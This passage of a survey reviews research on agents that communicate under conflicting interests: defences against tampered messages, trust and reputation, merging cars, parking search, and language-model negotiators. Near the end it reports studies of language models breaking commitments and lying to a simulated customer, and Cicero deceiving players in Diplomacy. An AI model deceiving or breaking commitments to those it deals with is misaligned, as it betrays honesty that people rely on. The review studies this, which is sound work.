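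Hu and colleagues tested Herald in a StarCraft battle with six agents, in which 90% of ordinary messages were lost. The checker restored much of the performance that altered messages had destroyed, even when attackers altered more messages than in training. But under mild tampering, the team sometimes won more often without the checker. A message with 10 of its 33 fields changed still had 23 correct ones, which were useful because so few messages got through. A message in which a self-interested sender exaggerates one number would often be useful too. Hu and colleagues also trained a separate checker for each kind of tampering, but a receiver would not normally know which kind to expect. They report no test of the checker with honest messages only, so its effect on performance in ordinary use is unknown.

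Receivers can also check messages with the help of other agents. In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent passes on what it heard from its neighbours, so a receiver gets the same information by several routes and can compare the copies. This exposes tampering along the way, but not a lie by the original sender, because all the copies then agree. The more common approach is to discard the most extreme values, which leaves a bias because false values within the accepted range still count.

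A receiver can use voting to guard against false messages without identifying them. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) proposes a method called AME, in which the receiver draws random subsets of its messages, works out an action from each and takes the most common action. Suppose it has eight messages, two of them false, and uses every possible pair. Of the 28 pairs, 15 contain only honest messages, so any action with more than 13 votes was chosen by at least one of those 15. With three false messages, only 10 pairs are fully honest, and this guarantee is much harder to obtain. Voting also assumes that several senders know the same thing. This is not true at a merge, where only the ramp car knows the state of its brakes.

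### Limiting how far one message can move an action

A receiver that cannot decide whether a message is true can still reduce its effect. In most systems a neural network mixes all the messages together, and it is hard to turn down one of them. Yu and colleagues keep them separate in their system, ADMAC. The receiver computes

v = b + Σⱼ wⱼ uⱼ

Here b lists the receiver's preferences among its actions based on what it has seen, uⱼ lists the preferences that message j suggests, and wⱼ is a reliability weight between 0 and 1. The receiver chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to that action's total in v.

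Suppose the main-road car starts with a preference of 1 for keeping its speed and 0 for yielding, and a warning adds 3 to yielding. The car yields with probability 27% without the warning, 88% if the warning has full weight and 40% if its weight is 0.2. The weight scales the amount a message adds to a preference but doesn't cap it, so a message with a very strong suggestion can still affect the car's choice at a low weight.

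A classifier sets the weight given to each message. Yu and colleagues first train the team with honest messages, then replace two thirds of the messages with altered ones and label each message as reliable or unreliable. A message counts as reliable if it favours the action the receiver would most likely have taken had nobody tampered with the messages, so an altered message can be reliable and an honest one unreliable. This definition suits a receiver that cares only about acting well, but the researchers can label messages this way only because they know what the honest messages were. With self-interested senders, there may be no honest version to compare against.

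In three tasks, each with five agents, ADMAC had the best overall performance of the four systems tested. Agents trained against altered messages did better than undefended ones under strong attack, but slightly worse when all messages were honest. AME's protection reduced performance much more, because following the majority kept agents from using information that only one teammate had. ADMAC has a milder form of this weakness. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it becomes less robust when messages carry unique information, since the receiver has little to judge them by. This is a serious limitation in mixed-motive games, where the most useful message is often about something only the sender knows.

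### Training against a channel that fails

DMAC, introduced by Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, has the clearest measurement of how much a defense lowers performance when no messages are false. They noticed that teams come to depend on a few links. In one trained system, T2MAC, 30% of the links carried nearly 70% of the messages. If one of these links fails or carries false information, the whole team can fail, so DMAC retrains the team to spread its communication more evenly.

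1. A second set of agents, the adversary, watches the trained team. It has one agent for each pair of team members, or 36 for a team of nine, and each decides at every step whether to block its pair's link.
2. The adversary's reward is the inverse of a weighted sum of the team's reward and the number of blocked links. It therefore earns most by doing a lot of damage with few blocks, which teaches it to find the links that matter.
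3. The team trains again, now with the adversary blocking links. It learns to get the information it needs in other ways.

The adversary never sends a false message. Ma and colleagues then tested whether the retrained teams could also cope with false messages, including those from an attacker trained to minimise the team's reward. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes for T2MAC in a StarCraft battle and at a simulated road junction, where ten cars must cross without colliding. The R-MACRL filter tries to detect false messages and restore the originals.

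| Defence | StarCraft, honest | Junction, honest | StarCraft, learned attack | Junction, learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 45.8 |
| AME | 82.2 | 91.9 | 37.6 | 50.8 |
| R-MACRL | 80.9 | 90.8 | 33.2 | 47.4 |
| DMAC | 83.7 | 93.8 | 60.4 | 70.4 |

With honest messages, DMAC raised the success rate by about two points, though the team's extra training may account for some of that gain. R-MACRL lowered the rate slightly because, Ma and colleagues explain, it sometimes "repaired" correct messages. AME did no harm here but did in the experiments by Yu and colleagues, probably because their tasks depended more on facts that only one agent knew. The harm a defence does when messages are honest therefore seems to depend on how much the senders' knowledge overlaps.

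Even with DMAC, the attack cut the StarCraft success rate by 23 points. DMAC also works by giving a team other ways to get the same information. A car that learned to rely less on any one message would be harder to deceive about a ramp car's brakes, but it would have no better information about them.

Song, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, object that many of these defences add stages to communication, so training and deployment take more resources. They propose messages in a structured code that stays readable when the channel distorts it. This helps against noise and tampering, but a self-interested sender can still lie in any code.

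### Remembering who sent what

A receiver that cannot check a message when it arrives may later learn whether it was true, and can then adjust its trust in the sender. In the language-model system of *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026), a sender's weight depends on its past performance, its agreement with the majority and a separate verifier's score for its current reasoning. Receivers must treat opinions from low-weight senders as counterexamples to verify, not as evidence.

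Pant and Yu use a trust score between 0 and 1 that falls three times as fast after a defection as it rises after cooperation, along with a slower-moving reputation score that preserves the long-term record. If each step had a fixed size, a sender that was honest three times out of four would keep the same trust score, and the score of one that lied more often would fall. The ratio the designer chooses therefore determines how often a sender can lie without losing trust.

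Records of past behaviour can also reveal which agents are faulty. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) added a detector to a network of traffic lights that had learned to communicate. On a grid of 25 lights under one kind of attack, a faulty light got a higher suspicion score than a healthy one 84% of the time. On a grid of 100 lights, the figure was 98% for two other kinds of attack. Murimi stresses that detecting faulty agents is separate from limiting the harm they do.

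All of this requires the receiver to recognise the sender. Cao and colleagues tested the effect of recognition in their experiment with a community of ten partners, of which one or five were prosocial. In some versions, each partner had a name-tag, so the agent could learn how that partner behaved. The table shows a self-interested agent's own reward, as a share of the maximum, against the prosocial partners when the two could see each other's proposals but could not send free messages.

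| The agent's position | Prosocial partners | Without name-tags | With name-tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves first | 1 of 10 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Moves first | 5 of 10 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Moves second | 1 of 10 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Moves second | 5 of 10 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Recognizing partners helped the agent find the ones it could exploit. With only free messages, it took 97% to 100% from the prosocial partners, with or without name-tags. A prosocial agent gained less from name-tags and sometimes did slightly worse with them. The one community whose free messages carried information had no name-tags. Cao and colleagues suspect that agents with name-tags could tell prosocial partners from selfish ones without listening to them, so they had less reason to develop a code.

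Name-tags did not make anyone honest, which is not surprising, since the agents played single games and could not punish a liar later.

### When a lie costs more than it gains

Suppose a delivery van on the ramp and the same commuter's car on the main road often meet at a merge. On one morning in ten, the van is heavily loaded and needs a gap, which is worth 10 to it. On other mornings, a gap is worth 1. The car loses 1 by opening a gap, but it loses 5 if it doesn't open one for a loaded van, because it then has to brake hard. Without any information about the van's load, the car would keep its speed, since its expected loss is then 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 it loses by opening a gap.

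The car follows a simple rule. It opens a gap whenever the van says it is loaded, until it discovers that the van has lied, and then it ignores the van for good. Three numbers decide whether the van gains by lying on a light morning:

- g, what the lie earns immediately, here 1;
- v, what the car's trust is worth to the van per meeting, here 0.1 × 10 = 1;
- p, the probability that the car discovers the lie, perhaps because it sees the van pull away quickly.

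Let δ be the probability, after each meeting, that the two will meet again. The expected number of future meetings is δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which is δ/(1 − δ). The van does at least as well by being honest if

p · v · δ/(1 − δ) ≥ g, or equivalently δ ≥ g/(g + pv)

| Chance that the car discovers the lie | Expected future meetings needed | Chance of meeting again needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 50% |
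| 50% | 2 | 67% |
| 25% | 4 | 80% |
| 10% | 10 | 91% |

A learning agent also discounts future meetings by a factor γ, so γ times the chance of meeting again replaces δ. Agents that train on single encounters, as Cao's did, have a δ of 0, so no threat can make honesty worthwhile for them.

Permanent distrust also hurts the car, which loses 0.1 per meeting on average while it can trust the van and 0.5 once it ignores the van's messages. Even an honest van would lose the car's trust after 50 meetings on average if the car wrongly judged one true request in five to be a lie. A shorter punishment can be enough to deter lying. With δ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the van loses 0.86 if the car ignores it for two meetings, which is less than it gains from the lie, and 1.22 if the car ignores it for three, which is more.

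The car must also be willing to carry out its threat. If the van were loaded on three mornings in ten, the car would lose 1.5 on average by ignoring it and only 1 by yielding every time. The car would then do best to yield even to a van known to lie, so the van would have no reason to be honest. Distrust therefore protects a receiver best when ignoring the sender is not too dangerous.

### Reputation among strangers

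Most cars at a merge never meet again, so a sender that lies usually loses nothing with that receiver. It can still lose if other receivers hear about the lie. If a share s of the receivers it will meet later know about the lie, the expected loss is s times as large as before. With p = 0.5 and s = 0.2, the van would need ten expected future merges to make honesty worthwhile, instead of two. The sender must also keep the same identity, since receivers could not connect a renamed sender to its past lies.

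Agents can learn to maintain such records. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents COOPER, a method in which agents learn both how to rate others and how to act on the ratings, using only the rewards from their environment. When the agents trained with copies of themselves, cooperation and shared rating norms emerged together, although copies are more likely than strangers to agree on what a rating means. In *Gossip Agents* (2026), each agent rates those it directly observes by a fixed rule, and these opinions spread through a changing network to form a reputation signal without a central record. The signal also affects each agent's reward, which gives the agents a reason to care about reputation that real agents with their own goals might lack.

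An agent could also spread false gossip about a rival, so a receiver has to judge the reporters as well as the sender, using the same checks, which have the same limits.

Repetition does not guarantee honesty. *When Agents Lie* (2026) had language models play six games for ten rounds each and recorded how often they broke their stated commitments. Claude quickly became more honest in two of the games, and in one of them its trust in the other players rose from 1.00 to 4.19. In one of those two games, GPT broke its commitments from the first round onward, and its trust stayed between about 1.0 and 1.2. In another, GPT broke its commitments more often over time, apparently because it had learned that others would volunteer. The changes may reflect habits that the prompts triggered as much as calculation about the future.

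A receiver's caution may not change the sender's behaviour. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), language models dealt with a simulated customer that began with low, medium or high trust. Among the 11 models most inclined to deceive, the share of lies was near 38% at all three levels. Initial trust mainly affected whether the customer detected the lies and whether they succeeded. Customers that began with more trust also lost more of it.

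## Vehicles at merges and in car parks

How much a car needs such defences depends on the subject of the message, because senders gain from lying about some subjects but not others. Most of the useful messages cars could send each other fall into four kinds.

| Message | Example | Who gains if others believe a true one | When does a lie pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | "There is ice after the bend" | Every car heading there | Hardly ever |
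| Intention | "I am going first" | Both cars, although each would rather go first | Rarely, because misleading the other car risks a crash |
| Urgency | "I have to get to the hospital" | The sender, at the expense of whoever waits | Always, unless lying has a price |
| Free parking space | "There is a space on the corner" | Cars that are still looking | When the sender is still looking too |

A milder problem than dishonesty is that cars may have no reason to send hazard warnings at all. A car that has already passed an icy patch loses almost nothing by warning others, but it gains nothing either. *Data-centric Misbehavior Detection in VANETs* (2011), a paper on false alerts in networks of cars, points out that sending alerts uses power, so a car that acts only to protect itself has no motive to send them. It suggests awarding points for correct alerts, deducting points for false ones, and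 giving free service to cars above some threshold.

A warning about the sender's own state, such as "I can't brake in time", belongs in the same category as a claim of urgency, because it also gets the sender the gap.

### The merge in numbers

Suppose two cars reach a merge together and each can go or yield. The table gives one car's payoffs, and the game is symmetric.

| | The other car goes | The other car yields |
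|---|---|---|
| Go | −10 | 4 |
| Yield | 2 | 0 |

In each of the two stable outcomes, one car goes and the other yields, but the cars cannot tell which outcome they are in. If they are strangers running the same software, they can only choose at random. Let p be the probability that the other car goes. Going earns 4(1 − p) − 10p, or 4 − 14p, and yielding earns 2p. These are equal at p = 1/4, where each car's expected payoff is 0.5. Both cars then go in 6.25% of encounters, and both yield in 56.25%.

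Now let both cars announce "go" or "yield" at the same moment before they act. If the announcements differ, the cars do what they said, which is safe because neither gains by breaking its word. If the announcements match, the cars ignore them and choose at random as before. The economist Joseph Farrell published this construction in 1987. If the other car announces "go" with probability q, a car expects

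- 4(1 − q) + 0.5q from announcing "go",
- 2q + 0.5(1 − q) from announcing "yield".

These are equal at q = 0.7, and each car's expected payoff is then 1.55. The announcements differ 42% of the time. In the other 58% they match, which leaves the cars in the same situation as before they announced, so both go in about 3.6% of all encounters.

Rounds of talk beyond the second add little. Each car's expected payoff is 1.93 with two rounds and almost 2 with three, and no number of rounds raises it above 2, which is what a car gets by yielding. When further talk is worth nearly 2, a car gains almost nothing by yielding immediately, so both keep announcing "go". Even with unlimited time, 40% of encounters would end without agreement.

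| Rule | Each car expects | Both go | Both yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0.5 | 6.25% | 56% |
| One round of announcements | 1.55 | 3.6% | 33% |
| Two rounds | 1.93 | 2.7% | 24% |
| Fair coin from a roadside unit | 3 | 0% | 0% |

The last row replaces talk with a trusted radio unit beside the road. It tosses a fair coin and tells both cars which one goes first. A car told to go gets 4 if it obeys and 0 if it doesn't, and a car told to yield gets 2 if it obeys and −10 if it doesn't, so both do best to obey. Each averages 3, the most that two cars can get if they share equally. The unit has no extra information about the situation, and it helps only because both cars receive the result of the same coin toss.

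A fixed rule, such as priority for the main road, does as well as a coin flip for a car that is on the main road half the time. Neither takes account of which car is in a greater hurry.

### A price on urgency

Suppose that going first is worth 6 to an urgent car and 4 to an ordinary one. The main road has priority, so a car on the ramp normally yields and gets 2. If a ramp car could go first by sending the free message "I'm urgent", an ordinary one would send it too, because 4 is more than 2.

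If priority costs 3, an ordinary ramp car that buys it gets 1, which is less than it gets by yielding, while an urgent one gets 3. Only the urgent car pays, so the main-road car can believe its claim to be urgent. Any price between 2 and 4 has this effect. If the money goes to the main-road car, that car also gains, getting 2 + 3 = 5 instead of 4.

The right price depends on what a car gets if it doesn't pay. If the roadside coin decides between cars that have not paid, an ordinary car expects 3 without paying and an urgent one expects 4. An urgent car facing a non-payer would then refuse a price of 3, and only a price between 1 and 2 would lead urgent cars to pay and ordinary cars to refuse.

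Lin and Jabari (2020), in *Pay for intersection priority*, propose payments of this kind at intersections.

1. Each car reports how much an hour is worth to its occupants.
2. The intersection's controller uses the reports to find an order of passing that reduces the total cost of waiting.
3. Cars that gain time under the new order pay the cars that lose time.

The group that gains time, A, ends up with

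½(ω + S_A − S_B)

where ω is the highest total payoff that the two groups can reach together, and S_A and S_B are what each would get if they failed to agree. In the merge game each car would threaten to go, so both would get −10 and the two threats cancel. The cars therefore split the total evenly. An urgent and an ordinary car can reach 6 + 2 = 8 together, so the urgent car goes first, pays 2, and each ends up with 4. Two ordinary cars can reach 6, so one pays the other 1 and each gets 3.

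An ordinary car that claimed to be urgent when it met another ordinary car would go first but pay 2, leaving it with 2 instead of 3. In this small example, though, an urgent car can gain by understating its value. If it claimed a value of 5, it would still go first against an ordinary car but pay only 1.5.

Lin and Jabari simulated an intersection of four three-lane roads with 1,200 vehicles an hour and let one car at a time misreport while the others were honest. With payments, exaggerating or understating tended to cost the liar money. Without payments, a car always gained by exaggerating. They also tested whether a driver could make money by stopping in the road and collecting payments for giving way. This driver lost money in every scenario, largely because the queue behind the stopped car kept winning priority and having to pay for it.

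The cars in this study have a real conflict of interest, and the study is the clearest evidence here that urgency claims need a price. But the cars are not learning agents, and Lin and Jabari did not test several cars lying at once, so the result does not show what would happen if every car searched for a profitable report.

Two other studies address misreporting to roadside equipment. In *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* (2018), each car reports a passing time to an intersection manager, which serves cars in order of arrival. Sayin, Lin and colleagues derive the equilibria among strategic cars and design a mechanism under which no car gains by misreporting. *Signaling Game-based Misbehavior Inspection in V2I-enabled Highway Operations* (2018) considers travellers who misreport their vehicle's class to get a service meant for another, and treats inspection as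 a deterrent, for instance with cameras that read number plates. Inspection suits this case because a camera can identify a car's class, though not whether its driver is late.

### Telling the other car the plan

A car that announces a plan and keeps to it can greatly help a merging car. Mahajan and Zhang (2023) tested this in *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving*, using a motorway simulator with one self-driving car in the lane next to the ramp, another on the ramp and four simulated human drivers. The motorway car drew one of four plans at random: keep going, move left, speed up or slow down. It carried out the last three at one of three points along the road. The ramp car learned to merge by Q-learning, with a reward that favoured speed, a quick merge and safe distances, and a penalty of 5 for a crash.

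The table gives the ramp car's reward, averaged over five training runs, and the number of runs that ended with a policy that crashed. For the plans with a turning point, it shows the middle of the three.

| Motorway car's plan | Reward, plan shared | Reward, plan hidden | Runs that crash, shared | Runs that crash, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 2.73 | 1.42 | 0 | 1 |
| Move left | 3.48 | 2.86 | 0 | 0 |
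| Speed up | 2.99 | 2.66 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow down | 2.90 | 1.44 | 0 | 1 |

When the ramp car knew that the motorway car would slow down, it merged in front at full speed. When it did not know, it also slowed down and merged behind a car that was already slow. When the motorway car slowed at the last of the three points, two of the five runs without shared plans ended in a crash.

The two cars had separate rewards, but the motorway car could not announce a false plan. It followed fixed rules, kept to its announced plan, and behaved the same way whether or not it shared the plan. The experiment therefore measures how much the receiver gains from a true and binding announcement. It does not address why a car would make one, and Mahajan and Zhang leave the choice of plan to future work. They note that the ramp car did best when the motorway car moved left, so a motorway car choosing its plan would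 also have to decide how much weight to give the ramp car's interests.

### Selfish drivers who signal

*Modelling Implicit and Explicit Communication Between Road Users* (Bitar, Solernou Crusat and Watling, 2024) models a merge between two drivers who each consider only their own payoff. The driver in the main lane first chooses whether to let the other driver in or block them, and the joining driver then joins or waits. Each driver's payoff depends on comfort, distance, speed and, for the joining driver, time spent waiting, with a penalty of 250 for a crash.

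The joining driver doesn't know whether the main-lane driver is paying attention, or whether that driver will tailgate anyone who cuts in. It starts with known probabilities: 45% that the other driver is attentive and cooperative, 30% attentive and punitive, and 25% distracted. It then updates them from what it sees. A friendly gesture is four times as likely from an attentive, cooperative driver as from an attentive, punitive one, and eight times as likely as from a distracted one. Seeing a friendly gesture therefore raises the joining driver's probability that the other driver is attentive and cooperative from 45% to about 81%.

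Bitar and colleagues simulated 30,000 encounters under each of three conditions, using the same random drivers each time. The table shows the results when neither driver knew the other's preferences. Payoffs closer to zero are better.

| What the joining driver can read | Crashes | Near misses | Main-lane driver's payoff | Joining driver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 63 | −1.154 | −0.967 |
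| The other car's acceleration | 12 | 74 | −1.085 | −0.909 |
| Acceleration, eye contact and gestures | 9 | 74 | −1.017 | −0.827 |

Both drivers gained on average, so the signals meet the requirement that both sides benefit. The payoff differences are statistically significant, but the crash counts are too small to be strong evidence. Near misses rose, which Bitar and colleagues attribute to joining drivers taking more, but better calculated, risks. When the drivers knew each other's preferences, reading the acceleration gave most of the benefit, and gestures added no significant improvement.

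Bitar and colleagues conclude that cooperative communication can emerge from selfish motives. The drivers' rewards conflict, but the model sets the probabilities of their signals instead of letting them choose. An attentive cooperative driver makes a friendly gesture 80% of the time and a threatening one 10% of the time. A cooperative driver who wanted to keep the lane might do better by always making threatening gestures. If every such driver did so, the threats would carry less information and the joining driver would have less reason to heed them. The simulation shows that informative signals help both drivers on average, but not that a selfish driver would keep sending them.

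Acceleration is a more credible signal than a gesture because the driver has to give something up to send it. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) models two vehicles as persuading each other over two steps, on the grounds that every action in traffic conveys information, whether or not the driver means it to.

In *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025), a self-driving car at an intersection uses its motion as a signal to influence a human driver. The paper adds a trust parameter to the standard persuasion model and derives the minimum trust at which a signal can have an effect. In simulation, the method avoided all collisions, while cars that did not signal or did not adjust to the driver's trust caused congestion or collisions. The human drivers were also simulated, so their trust behaved as the model assumed.

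### Making cars care about each other

A designer can also reduce the conflict itself. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2022), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, trained self-driving cars on a blend of rewards,

R = r cos φ + r′ sin φ

where r is the car's own reward, r′ is the combined reward of the others, and the angle φ sets the balance. At 0° the car is self-interested, at 45° it weighs both equally, and at 90° it ignores its own reward. This amounts to a weight of w = tan φ on the others' rewards. A second angle divides r′ between other self-driving cars and human drivers.

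Toghi and colleagues trained self-driving cars for a merge in which a car on a ramp had to join a line of self-driving and human-driven cars or hit a barrier. Training lasted 15,000 episodes, and the cars were tested on 2,000 new ones. When the self-driving cars were self-interested, a human-driven car on the ramp failed to merge in most episodes, and a self-driving one failed in more than a third. Self-driving cars that were rewarded for how both human-driven and self-driving cars did learned to open a gap. In one example, a car slowed down, moved left to let the ramp car in and then moved back. Both human-driven and self-driving cars travelled farther on average than when the self-driving cars were self-interested.

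Crashes and failed merges were least common at an angle φ between the two extremes. Toghi and colleagues also found that one altruistic car could not open the gap alone, which matters if such cars spread gradually.

The researchers chose how much the cars' rewards conflicted, but no car could gain by misreporting, because the cars shared what they saw automatically and never announced plans. All of them also ran the same policy, so the experiment doesn't show what a car with φ near zero would do among altruistic ones. A carmaker that sells to buyers in a hurry has a reason to set φ that low.

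*Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* offers some evidence from a driving simulation with 21 people. Each participant and a self-driving car had to merge into each other's lanes, communicating only through their movements. The researchers varied the car's selfishness over six levels, and both merged faster when the car balanced its own reward with the participant's.

### When messages get lost

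Radio links between cars also lose messages by accident. In *CAV Unsignalised Intersection Crossing with Unreliable Emergent Communication*, Kontogiorgis and Bouroche (2024) trained four systems on perfect links and then tested them on unreliable ones. The systems were CommNet, IC3Net, TarMAC and GA-Comm, which uses attention to work out which cars' messages matter. Up to five cars crossed a junction of two one-way lanes on a 7 × 7 grid. Each car could see very little of its surroundings and could only advance or brake. The table gives the percentage of episodes without a collision.

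| Link | CommNet | IC3Net | GA-Comm | TarMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 91.4 |
| Random noise added to messages | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 91.1 |
| Whole and partial messages lost | 94.9 | 98.9 | 90.7 | 91.4 |

Noise made little difference, but lost messages hurt CommNet and GA-Comm. Kontogiorgis and Bouroche suggest that IC3Net copes better because its gate already exposes agents to missing messages during training. They attribute TarMAC's steady performance to its architecture. But TarMAC was also the worst system on a perfect link, and it may perform equally well when messages are lost because it hardly uses them. A test of positive listening would help show whether this is the case.

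These results come from one training run per system on the easiest version of the task. The cars cooperated, so none of them had a reason to lie. Random noise also does not represent lies well, because a self-interested sender would choose the false message that helps it most.

### Cars that talk in English

In *Towards Natural Language Communication for Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Self-Play*, Cui, Tang and colleagues (2025) let language models drive simulated cars and talk to each other. The later version, *CoopReflect* (2026), reports fuller results. Every half second of simulated time, each car received a written description of what it could see and any messages from other cars, then produced a driving command and a message in plain English.

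The cars learned without any change to the model's weights. After a failure caused by poor cooperation, they held a debriefing in which one car proposed a joint strategy and the others responded in turn. Each car wrote lessons that went into its prompt for the next drive. The researchers compared these cars with others that reflected on their failures separately, and with others that corrected their past decisions and later looked up similar cases. The table shows the percentage of cars that collided, averaged over three training runs. "Silent" cars could not send messages.

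| Training | Merge, silent | Merge, talking | Exit, silent | Exit, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 67 | 33 | 53 |
| Separate reflection | 15 | 20 | 33 | 54 |
| Corrected examples | 36 | 40 | 34 | 49 |
| Joint debriefing | – | 7 | – | 18 |

Communication reduced collisions among untrained cars at the merge but worsened results at the motorway exit. After separate training, cars that communicated did slightly worse than silent ones at the merge and clearly worse at the exit, although the results varied greatly between runs. Cui and colleagues suggest that poorly learned messages may add noise. Only the debriefed cars did well in both settings, and they switched from long messages to short ones such as "hold" and "go".

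The researchers did not test the debriefed cars without messages on the road, so part of the gain may come from agreeing in advance who yields, which would work like a priority rule and need no messages. The experiments used gpt-4o-mini, a small model far weaker than current ones, which may coordinate better without a debriefing.

The model took about 10 seconds to make each decision. Cui and colleagues then trained a much smaller model to imitate the successful drives, which reduced the time to between 0.14 and 0.45 seconds. The small model had no collisions at the merge and a 3% collision rate at the exit.

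Each car had its own task, and two tasks could clash, but the rewards did not conflict in practice because the cars were prosocial agents, trained to maximize the total reward of the group. They also debriefed with cars they would meet again, which strangers at a merge cannot do.

No study described here trains a car on its own reward to decide what to tell a rival at a merge. Where the cars' interests differ, as in the experiments by Mahajan and Zhang and by Bitar and colleagues, the program fixes the sender's messages. Cars learn or choose their own messages only in studies where they share a goal. The prediction that cars would announce intentions honestly and exaggerate urgency therefore rests on the theory, on the negotiation and grid games, and on Lin and Jabari's simulation.

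### Looking for a parking space

Parking increases the conflict because two cars cannot share a space. A car that is still searching helps a competitor by reporting a free space. A parked car doesn't compete, and one that is about to leave loses little by giving up its space. *The "ReadyPark" Collaborative Parking Search Strategy* (2021) uses this difference. It assumes a district with no free spaces, where a driver can park only by swapping with someone who is leaving.

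Kokolaki, Kollias and colleagues (2013), in *Opportunistically-assisted parking search*, simulated what happens when cars looking for parking withhold information or lie. Between 5 and 70 cars drove around a grid of streets 1,200 metres square with 25 spaces. Each car recorded whether the spaces it passed were free, and cars that came within 70 metres of each other exchanged records. Each car then headed for the free space in its records closest to its destination.

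Some cars were free riders, which took information but gave none. Others were liars, which reported every space near their own destination as taken and every other space as free. The researchers varied the share of misbehaving cars from none to all.

When half the cars were free riders, average search times and distances from the space to the destination did not get worse. Search times rose noticeably only when 80% of the cars withheld information. When all of them did, they parked closer to their destinations but took longer to find a space. In almost all cases, cars that withheld information or lied did no better than honest ones.

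This seems to contradict the claim that a searching car loses by sharing what it knows. The simulation suggests that when spaces are scarce, a report of a free one reaches many cars, which all head for it, and most arrive too late. The information is then worth little, so a car gains little by hiding it. Lies can also backfire or help other cars by accident, because a false report sometimes corrects an outdated one.

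Kokolaki and colleagues added vehicles that only collected and passed on information. A few of these vehicles made up for the free riders, but they had almost no effect against liars because they passed on the false reports too.

The cars in this study have a real conflict of interest, but those that lie all follow the same fixed rule instead of learning. A car that learned which lies benefit it, as Blumenkamp and Prorok's self-interested agent did, might find a more effective lie than marking a whole area as full.

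*Robust cooperative car-parking* (2020) simulates cars that exchange messages while looking for spaces in a car park of 1,000 by 500 metres with 120 spaces. Each car announces which area it is heading for, and a car that hears a closer rival announce the same area goes elsewhere if there may not be enough spaces. Cars can also tell each other that an area is full. A car can therefore keep others out of an area by lying about where it is heading or by falsely saying the area is full, and groups of cars can lie together. In the simulations, false messages substantially reduced the benefit of cooperating, and methods for detecting deception limited this loss.

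In the first system, cars exchange records of spaces, which soon go out of date anyway, while in the second, an announcement directly makes another car give way, as a warning does at a merge. This difference may explain why the two studies disagree, but that is a guess, because the car parks, the numbers of cars and the lies also differ.

### What the message standards cover

Standards bodies, including ETSI in Europe and SAE in the United States, define what messages vehicles can exchange, so real cars would not invent their own codes. *Robust cooperative car-parking* describes a three-step rollout.

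1. Cars share their status, such as their position, and warnings of events on the road.
2. Cars share what their sensors detect, which extends each car's view.
3. Cars share intentions and coordinate manoeuvres.

As of 2020, only the messages for the first step had standards and extensive field tests behind them, and even those had seen only limited deployment. The order of the steps roughly follows the incentives, since cars have little to gain by lying about hazards, while the later steps involve plans and requests, where interests begin to clash.

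A 2021 SAE standard, which Mahajan and Zhang summarise, distinguishes sharing status from sharing intent, which is information about the sender's future actions. The receiver does not have to accept this information, and the sender carries out its plan however the receiver responds. An announced intent is therefore a commitment by definition, although the definition alone does not ensure that the sender keeps it.

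The IEEE 1609.2 standard protects messages between vehicles against spoofing and eavesdropping, so a receiver can be more confident about which car sent a message. This makes it easier to link a reputation to a particular car. But a car with valid credentials can still falsely report that its brakes are weak or that a street is full, and *Robust cooperative car-parking* argues that receivers need separate ways to detect such lies.

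## Agents that negotiate in natural language

Agents built on language models do not have to invent a code, because the models learn what words mean from human text before they enter a game. The cars that Cui and colleagues let talk in English are one example. Chen and colleagues draw the same contrast between agents that develop a protocol from scratch and models that start with a language. Agents that start with a language do not begin by sending noise that nobody reads, and models from different companies can understand each other when they first meet. It is still open whether the messages are true and whether the other side believes them.

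Some researchers only prompt a language model with the rules and payoffs, and it plays without further training. Others train the model on the game's reward, as earlier researchers did with small networks. The theory of learned communication applies directly only to the trained models. A prompted model can take the payoffs into account, but they have never changed its weights, so any honesty it shows comes from the human text it was trained on, from its training as a helpful assistant, or from its reasoning during the game.

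### Cicero

The best-known negotiating program is Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players bargain in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, without being bound by what they said. According to Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Cicero reached human-level play by coupling a language model with a planning module that proposed joint actions.

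Cicero, an agent that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, used a planner to predict what the other players would do and to choose moves for itself and for the player it was talking to. A language model then wrote a message to fit those moves, and filters removed messages that made no sense or would have hurt Cicero's position. The language model learned to write from human games, without reward for winning. In 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average of the human players.

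A message therefore matched Cicero's plan when Cicero sent it, but Cicero kept replanning, and nothing made it keep to an earlier plan or warn a partner that it had dropped one. Its designers described it as largely honest. Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in a 2024 review of deception by AI systems. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea, promised England its protection there, and then told Germany that England had been fooled. Tying messages to plans makes a statement of intent true when the agent sends it, but not self-committing, because following through may no longer be the agent's best move when the time comes.

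### Advice from a biased adviser

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses the Crawford–Sobel model to test prompted language models. The language model is the sender, which is given the state (a number between 0 and 1), its bias and the payoff rule, and writes one short message. The receiver is a statistical program that learns from the model's other messages which states usually lead to similar messages, and responds with the average of those states. The researchers preregistered a design with four models and 12,000 messages, then extended it to eight models and 39,569 messages.

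The table compares the models' messages with the finest equilibrium, the one with the most intervals. The information score is 1 if the message shows which twentieth of the range the state lies in, and 0 if it shows nothing about where it lies. The sender's equilibrium losses follow from the formulas for the interval lengths.

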